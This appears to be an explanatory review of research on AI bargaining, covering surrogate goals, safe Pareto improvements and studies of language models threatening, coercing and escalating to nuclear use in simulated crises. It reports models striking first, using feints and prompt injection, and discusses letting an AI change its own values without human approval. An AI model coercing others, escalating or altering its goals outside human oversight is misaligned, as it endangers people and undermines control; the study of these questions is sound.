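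Some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore gave the models long instructions to ignore harmless threats and give in to very effective ones. They sampled 20 responses to each threat and counted how often the model gave in.

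They compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on examples teaches the model to answer a surrogate threat as it would have answered the ordinary one.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, a fresh copy of the conversation, with no memory of the first, rewrites it as the ordinary threat. A third copy then responds to the rewritten message.
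- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same, except that the researchers fine-tune a model to do the rewriting.

The separate copies matter because a model that identifies a threat as a surrogate might refuse more often, since its user is in no danger.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Only GPT-3.5 received the fine-tuning, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. (The translator had 71 and 30.)

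The main measure of error compares the model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat, once it has the surrogate goal, with its original chance of giving in to the ordinary threat. The researchers squared the difference and averaged it over the scenarios. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Small samples exaggerate the error. With samples of 20, the average squared difference would be 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 points, even if the model's true chance of giving in to each threat were exactly half. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise, so some of their error estimates are slightly below zero.

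Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. For ordinary threats, the estimated errors for fine-tuning and the three-step method were both below zero, so the researchers detected no change in the models' behaviour. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

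A surrogate goal could also have side effects. An agent that wants to prevent money from being burned might campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. To check for this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody was making a threat but the model could stop money from burning. The table gives the approximate change in the model's chance of doing so.

| Method | Change in percentage points |
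|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Just over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 |

On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because it refused to answer more questions. Prompting left GPT-4's scores about the same but made it refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. None of the methods changed the models' stated opinions much.

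The three-step method succeeds partly by design. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model answers the same question in both cases, so the experiment mostly tested detection and translation. It also left out Alice, the threatener, so it can't show whether she would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it or change her threats. The models could only give in or refuse, but a real business might answer hostile advertising with its own, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Still, the results are reasonable evidence that building such an agent is not the hardest part of the problem.

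### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called *safe Pareto improvements* in 2022. In their setting, people leave a game to representatives and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play it. But they can give new instructions that in effect make the representatives play a different game. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if everyone is certain to do at least as well as in the original, however the representatives would have played it, and someone may do better.

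This certainty depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an action when another would be better for them whatever the other side does. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale used to measure each side's payoffs.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The second driver has the extra option of conceding completely, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second 0. Swerving is always better for the second driver, so nobody expects a concession, but the drivers can use the option to build a better game.

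| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new game the drivers only announce "dare" or "swerve", and they have committed in advance to how they will act on the announcements. If the first announces "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 of the 8. If both announce "dare", they hold a lottery in which they collide with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

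Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve. In both games, daring is better than swerving only if the other driver dares less than one sixth of the time. But no outcome is worse for either driver, and most are better, so they can accept the change without agreeing on who would have won.

Keeping some risk of collision gives each driver a reason to announce "swerve". If the drivers always swerved after both announced "dare", each would get 3, the same as by announcing "swerve" against "dare", and that reason would disappear. A driver who had expected to get 5 because the other would yield might then end up with 3, and would have been right to reject the change.

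### Promises that others can check afterwards

Alice can't tell what Bob's agent cares about just by watching it refuse a threat. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for improvements that need only promises about visible behaviour, so that anyone watching the game can detect a breach.

The simplest such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to use certain actions. Suppose each side in a dispute brings heavy weapons because a side with light ones would be helpless against heavy ones. If both promise to bring light weapons, and this softens all the outcomes in the same proportion, they can have the same dispute with less damage.

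Another kind uses what the paper calls a *token game*, which consists of announcements like those of the two drivers. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* distinguishes token games that lead to definite actions from those that use a lottery. Definite actions guarantee each side its new payoff, whereas a lottery delivers that payoff only on average and requires a random draw that both sides trust. The third kind applies when the sides can credibly reveal how they would have played and so can promise to act on that information.

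Safe improvements can be hard to find. For some types of promise, even deciding whether a game has one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large game. Discovering a breach afterwards also doesn't undo it. If one side brings heavy weapons after all, the other may not survive, so these promises still need a penalty that makes breaking them unattractive.

The 2026 paper also lets the sides pay each other. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions a side, payments made safe improvements based on token games much more common and more valuable. The payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since money can shift the gains from one side to the other.

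### Programs that read each other

Two countries that are about to fight over some land could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have. They would avoid the damage of fighting without either softening its demands. But one country may insist on a lottery weighted by military strength and the other on a coin toss, so they would still have a bargaining problem, now over which safe improvement to adopt.

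*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for cases where each side submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing an action. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Their owners have different favourite times, but both would prefer a third time to not meeting at all. Each side submits a program that never budges, expecting the other's program to yield to it, so no meeting takes place.

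A *renegotiation program* consists of a default, which is whatever the side would have submitted anyway, and a list of outcomes it would accept in place of a failure. The program first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does, the two compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome would be wasteful, they look for one on both lists and carry it out. If the lists don't overlap, or if the other program doesn't renegotiate, the default applies.

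In the 40/60 game from the commitment race, two programs that each demand 60 of the 100 units both get nothing. Suppose Alice's program now lists every outcome in which Bob gets exactly 40 and she gets between 40 and 60, and Bob's does the same in reverse. The only outcome on both lists gives each side 40, which is what it would have got by conceding, and wastes the remaining 20 units.

Alice loses nothing by adding these outcomes. Bob could have had 40 by conceding, so her list doesn't reward him for holding out. If she also offered him 50, he might remove the outcomes that give him less, and she could end up worse off, so the guarantee stops at 40. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents with certain beliefs may fail to do any better than this guarantee, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. Alice's list can also depend on Bob's program, so that she doesn't offer 40 each to an opponent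 with whom she would have done better.

In general, the guaranteed payoff is the least a side could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In this game that is 40. If either side could take all 100, the guarantee would be zero, and two demands for everything would still leave both with nothing. The result is more useful when failure is worse than surrender. If a war would leave each side at −50, a guarantee of zero would be a large improvement.

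The proof relies on strong assumptions. The sides must submit their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and be able to read the programs exactly. When two programs seem equally good to a side, it must choose the one that accepts more outcomes. The sides also need a consistent rule for choosing among outcomes on both lists, although DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither side has much reason to care which rule.

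The most doubtful assumption is that nobody will punish a side for being willing to renegotiate. According to DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, the published program needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which lets opponents exploit it. If Bob knows he will get 40 even if talks fail, he can safely remove a 50–50 split from his list and hold out for 60. The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it, so Bob would lose it by trying to exploit it.

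### Cheaper failure may raise demands

Renegotiation has the same drawback as graded penalties for overlapping demands, which is that a milder clash makes a high demand more tempting. In the 40/60 game, if a clash gives each side 40, demanding 60 becomes safe:

| | The other demands 40 | The other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand 40** | 50 | 40 |
| **Demand 60** | 60 | 40 |

Demanding 60 is now never worse than demanding 40 and is sometimes better. If both sides therefore always demand 60, each gets 40, compared with an average of 48 each in the original game's random equilibrium. The guarantee still holds, because each side does better than it would have with the same demands and no renegotiation, but the option to renegotiate has changed what they demand.

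The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions meant to prevent this. *Participation independence* requires a side to make the same demands whether or not its opponent agrees to take part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the opponent would not take part. A side that always demands 60 because it expects most opponents to renegotiate meets the first condition but not the second. Because it also demands 60 from opponents who don't renegotiate, it may cause more real conflict than before. The agenda leaves open whether the second condition is necessary. The 40/60 game suggests that it is, at least if the aim is to leave people better off than they would be without renegotiation.

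A safe improvement that rescaled all the payoffs, as in the drivers' game, would avoid the problem, but the 40/60 game has none because three of its four outcomes already use all 100 units, and neither side can gain in any of those unless the other loses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The negotiators agree that if both demand 60, they will divide the 100 units normally and then hand them all to whoever holds a certain ticket. They sell the ticket beforehand and share the price. A clash still leaves them with nothing from the bargain, so they have the same reasons as before to avoid one. In the random equilibrium they clash 4 percent of the time, so the ticket is worth 4 units. If a buyer pays that much, each negotiator's average rises from 48 to 50.

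The buyer must have no influence on the negotiators. The negotiators must not commit to anything else before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, because they could infer from it what the buyer expects them to do. These conditions would be easier to arrange for software agents on a trading platform than for two governments on the brink of war.

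### Better than which alternative?

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification for his own idea. The argument for a surrogate goal shows only that Bob is better off if his agent has the goal than if it doesn't. A sensible person might choose neither agent, because Bob has other options. Once Alice threatens only to burn money, for instance, Bob would do better with an agent that refuses every threat, and Alice may expect him to switch to one.

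One answer is for Bob to decide how tough his agent should be as if surrogate goals did not exist, and only then decide whether to add one. This works if Alice can check that he made the first decision without thinking about the second, which seems hard to prove. Bob might also favour tougher agents without realising it, because they now cause him fewer losses.

DiGiovanni and colleagues go further towards closing the gap, because their argument starts from any program a side might be considering, including a very aggressive one. Given their assumptions about beliefs, a side never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation to its program. But the agenda now includes examining those assumptions more closely.

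### Commitments that come too early

Surrogate goals and renegotiation can't help agents that have already made commitments ruling them out. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AI systems have each locked a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If the successors can't replace a fight with something milder, they lose an improvement that both would welcome.

An agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other commitment about bargaining. An agent that already has the goal will set its demands carefully, because it cares about the threats it might provoke. If Bob sets the demands himself after deciding to add the goal, he has nothing to lose from threats to burn money and may ask for too much. Alice would then have good reason to reject the arrangement.

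Developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but this rule could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving systems could not adopt surrogate goals to make later conflicts less destructive. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone, and says this would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, since the AI would have to judge for itself whether a new goal counted as a surrogate and whether humans were really out of reach.

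According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but it is worth acting now because conflicts between them could be catastrophic and some of the mistakes would take little effort to avoid. The center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would block these improvements, identify which choices by AI developers could also block them, and prepare to hand some of the theoretical questions to AI research assistants. So far, it has found that models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material.

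## Language models in negotiations and simulated crises

In 2022 Walmart began using automated negotiators to revise supplier contracts that its staff had no time to handle individually, and AI agents have since negotiated legal contracts with each other (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Researchers can therefore begin to use real systems to test what Kokotajlo and others have argued about imagined ones.

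The ideal experiment would change only what a model expects its opponent to do. If the model then made more threats, the changed expectation would be the cause. Studies so far have not isolated expectation this well, so it is often unclear whether a model made threats because of what it expected its opponent to do or because of the rules, the prompt or the role it was playing.

### Attacking on the first move

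The closest study is Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). Two copies of the same language model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a peaceful opponent was best, followed by both staying peaceful, both attacking, and staying peaceful while the other attacked. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents didn't know that. Chupilkin ran 20 games with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini), then changed one feature at a time.

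| Version | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents | 81% | 0.5 |
| Agents know there are ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Agents can send messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

The agents also recorded private reasons for their choices. In the first version, some wanted to strike first as a precaution, and others wanted to keep cooperating because the game might last a long time. When there were three agents, they wrote more about vulnerability and pre-emption. When they knew the number of periods, they reasoned backwards from the last one, as rational players do in game theory.

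Models justify attacks by what they expect of others, but this game can't show whether they attack out of fear or greed. Within a single period, attacking ranks higher whatever the other agent does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent might attack even if it were certain its opponent wouldn't. The Japanese button experiment avoided this problem because nobody could win anything. A version of Chupilkin's game that ranked peace first would be a better test of fear.

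Adding a third agent raised the rate of war from 65 to 81 percent, but this is also weak evidence that each agent became more likely to attack. If the agents decided independently and were no more likely to attack than before, the rate would still rise to about 79 percent, because one more agent could start a war.

Oddly, the agents in the version with messages had become more peaceful before they read any. An agent could read a message only in the period after the other had sent it, and about 33 of the 34 wars in that version began in the first period. Perhaps it was enough to know that they could talk, or to write a message that the other would see. People in Khan's experiments also attacked less when they could talk first, but they had read each other's messages before choosing.

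### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few of the resulting arms races ended in nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne gave newer models a longer crisis and recorded what each expected the other to do.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models played six, and each model played one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out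 nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, which the models didn't see. The first nuclear warning scored 125, using a tactical nuclear weapon scored 450 and all-out war scored 1,000.

Payne reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents made its actions more extreme than the ones it had chosen. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

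Threats seemed to achieve little. Of 285 conditional threats, 27 percent preceded a less aggressive move by the opponent. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. But the other 73 percent include opponents who carried on as before rather than escalating, and judging the effect of threats would also require knowing how often opponents backed off without being threatened.

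| Model | Average error in forecasting the opponent | Average action, no deadline | Average action, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 points too aggressive | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43 points too peaceful | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 points too aggressive | 183 | 180 |

The forecasts only weakly support the idea that expecting aggression from opponents made the models more aggressive. GPT-5.2 fits this idea, since it underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be and was the mildest player when there was no deadline. But Gemini expected its opponents to be much harsher than they were, and it was on average no more aggressive than Claude, whose forecasts were nearly unbiased.

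Some of the escalation came from models expecting their opponents to show restraint, which is closer to the game of Chicken than to a spiral of fear. GPT-5.2 made many threats and often failed to act on them. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and escalated. GPT-5.2 lost all four of the no-deadline games it played against other models.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight games. In one game, it was losing on the final turn and used a nuclear weapon because the alternative was certain defeat. In another, it struck on turn 19 of 20, partly to counter a nuclear move it expected from Gemini, although Gemini was predicting that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons. The expectation of attack and the shortage of time therefore both contributed to at least one strike. The scenarios with deadlines also described higher stakes, such as the destruction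 of the government, so it is hard to say how much the deadline itself mattered.

### Rules and roles

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a side that got far enough ahead won. Conceding would have lost territory, and neither side gained anything from peace. The instructions also discouraged backing down, with a warning in one scenario that it would make allies defect and in another that it would bring challenges from around the world. The absence of concessions is therefore not very surprising.

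The briefings also gave the models alarming descriptions of each other. One called the opposing leader erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance. GPT-5.2 later described Gemini in almost the same words. That assessment looks like a summary of the briefing, although Payne counts it among the judgments that models formed for themselves. Gemini's boasts about using its unpredictability as a weapon may also come partly from its role, since the briefing described the leader it was playing as unpredictable.

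Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that identical briefings led to very different behaviour. In one game of the scenario where each side is warned that the other is about to launch a nuclear attack, Gemini went to all-out war by the fourth turn. In a game against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions because the intelligence was uncertain. Gemini then de-escalated, although Claude went on to win by gradually escalating. This is good evidence that models respond differently to the same warning, but it doesn't show that the overall level of aggression would have been as high under different rules.

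*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for single recommendations, with no opponent to beat and no score. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM), and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. If each choice in Payne's games had carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would have been used in fewer than half of the games. The models and questions differ, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that the design of Payne's game had a large effect.

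Jensen and colleagues also varied which country the model was advising while keeping the situation the same. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country was North Korea. The models may have been predicting what North Korea would do instead of judging what it should do, though countries can also have good reasons to choose differently in the same situation.

In other versions, added sentences warned that the country's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three models then chose nuclear options more often. The warning and the suggestion always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) finds that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

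Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and others, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But the models' answers changed with details of the scenario, so a single ranking of models and people by aggression would not mean much. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that has restrained human leaders, which would make them less prone to panic but also less afraid of the consequences of a nuclear war.

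### Copies of the same model

If many companies or governments use the same model, its copies will often face each other and might share expectations. Two copies could stay at peace without any agreement if both expect restraint, but they could also start an unwanted war if both expect an attack. A copy might also reason that the other will probably choose as it does, which would make restraint more attractive. The experiments support these arguments only in part.

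Payne's three games between copies of the same model went very differently. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear warnings. Two copies of Claude treated each other's threats as credible, escalated quickly and finished in seven turns, and two copies of Gemini finished in nine. But each model played only one game against itself, and GPT-5.2 and Claude played different scenarios.

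Chupilkin's games were all between copies of the same model. In the first version, nearly half of the wars began with only one side attacking, so in about a third of the games two copies with the same instructions made opposite choices. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so identical training doesn't guarantee identical decisions, and one copy's restraint was not a reliable sign that the other would hold back.

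Neither experiment compared models that were told they were facing a copy of themselves with models that weren't. That comparison would be an easy way to find out whether models use this information and whether it makes them more peaceful.

### Threats against an agent that can refuse

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tries to get another to approve something. In the part about coercion, the first agent punished the second as a demonstration in 65 percent of conversations and made a conditional threat in 54 percent. Some models made conditional threats in none of their conversations and others in nearly all, so any overall rate of threats by AI agents depends heavily on which models the researchers chose.

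The second agent identified the coercion in 80 percent of its refusals, and in 77 percent it said that the coercion had no bearing on its decision. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also said in 13 percent of its refusals that giving in would itself be a failure.

These replies are encouraging, because an agent that ignores threats gives others little reason to make them. But an agent's explanation may not reveal why it acted. The agents that approved wrote 71 sentences about the threats or their consequences, and never gave either as a reason for approving. An agent that gave in could easily have cited the merits of the request instead. Comparing approval rates with and without threats is a better test than reading explanations.

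Developers can also change how readily a model gives in to threats. For the surrogate-goal experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues told models to always yield to highly effective threats.

### Telling an agent to be tough

The competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues shows how much instructions matter in ordinary bargaining. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with all the others, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer. They could walk away without a deal, and some used prompt injection, writing messages that the other model may mistake for its own instructions.

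Another model rated how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth and, separately, dominance, so an agent could rate high on both. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more from theirs. In the lease and job offer negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, the warmer agents did better overall because they failed to reach a deal less often.

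People who negotiated with the agents tended to think better of the ones that other agents rated highly. This suggests that friendliness works on both people and agents.

A person might still tell their agent to be tough because they expect everyone else to. Suppose that two friendly agents reach a deal 90 percent of the time, two tough agents 60 percent, and a mixed pair 70 percent. Similar agents split 100 units equally, and in a mixed pair the tough agent gets 60. These are one side's average payoffs:

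| | The other agent is friendly | The other agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly agent** | 45 | 28 |
| **Tough agent** | 42 | 30 |

This is a Stag Hunt, so someone who expects a tough opponent does better by telling their own agent to be tough. But if two tough agents agreed only half the time, each would average 25, and a friendly agent would do better against either kind. Whether people can get trapped this way therefore depends on how often tough agents fail to agree with each other. The main analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues doesn't show how often that happens, because it relates each agent's results to its own warmth and dominance, not to its opponent's. Their data could be used to find out, since every agent met every other. Asking participants what they expected from their rivals would also have tested whether expectations led people to write tougher instructions.

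### Agents that read each other's programs

A tough instruction is a stronger commitment if the other side can read it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* by testing how well models understand programs. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time even after the researchers removed comments and revealing names. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

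That accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates only with programs it judges to be cooperative. In the researchers' version of the game, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent's judgment is right 88 percent of the time, a cooperative program averages 2.64 against it and a program that always defects averages 1.48. A program does better on average by cooperating as long as the agent's judgment is right more than about 71 percent of the time. But the test programs were not written to fool anyone, and a 12 percent chance of misreading the other side would be alarming if war were at stake.

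The researchers then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs that read each other's code. The model revised its programs over ten rounds, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive when it helped.

The instructions shaped the programs. Agents in the third group tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than those opponents. The cooperative agents relied heavily on defences against exploitation and sometimes copied the opponent's strategy. This suggests they allowed for the possibility of attack, but the experiment didn't vary how much aggression they had reason to expect.

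Code that others can inspect makes both promises and threats more credible. But as with Schelling's letters, both sides could still commit to incompatible demands before either has seen the other's. Kimi K2 could repair a bad program in the next round, but an agent can't revise a permanent commitment.

Instructions in plain English are weaker commitments than code, because the other side can't predict exactly what the model will do by reading them. When Jensen and colleagues gave models the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Someone who audits an agent's instructions would also need to test the agent many times, or have ordinary software enforce the important limits.

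Speed makes mistakes harder to correct. In most of Chupilkin's games that ended in war, the attack was the first move, so a supervisor who waited for the first sign of trouble would have been too late. Competition may also penalize slow thinking. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a simulated market in which nine language models competed with simpler negotiating programs. Each model had 90 seconds per response and forfeited the day's business if it kept running out of time. A time limit is sensible in a market, but it would be dangerous for agents about to make commitments they can't withdraw. None of these studies tested whether giving agents more time makes them less likely to fight.

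### Commitments that rule out better deals

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test whether models would make such commitments. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes what the tests should look for. A model would fail if it endorsed a commitment that prevents the two sides from later replacing a damaging fight with something milder, even if the user asked for the commitment. It would also fail if it made a high-stakes commitment without looking into alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so. The tests would also cover misunderstandings of how these arrangements work and overconfidence about questions on which experts disagree.

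Suppose a user tells an agent to lock its successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, whatever happens. A careful agent might suggest an exception that lets the successor accept a harmless substitute for a fight, as long as the other side doesn't demand more as a result. An agent that drafted the permanent demand without mentioning this option would have made the kind of mistake the tests are meant to detect. Excessive obedience or haste could cause this mistake even if the agent wasn't aggressive.

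DiGiovanni wants to focus on clear mistakes like this because broader attempts to change how models bargain could do harm. He has published a guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), on how to run the tests and which mistakes are clear enough to count.

Little is known yet about how often models fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests but gives no failure rate, and says that a staff shortage is holding back the work. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. Even a low failure rate could matter if agents make many commitments they cannot undo.

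The plan is to start with conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then use more realistic settings, including Payne's nuclear simulation. That simulation would probably need new rules first, because it decides the winner almost entirely by territory and would not reward two models for settling their dispute without destroying each other's forces.
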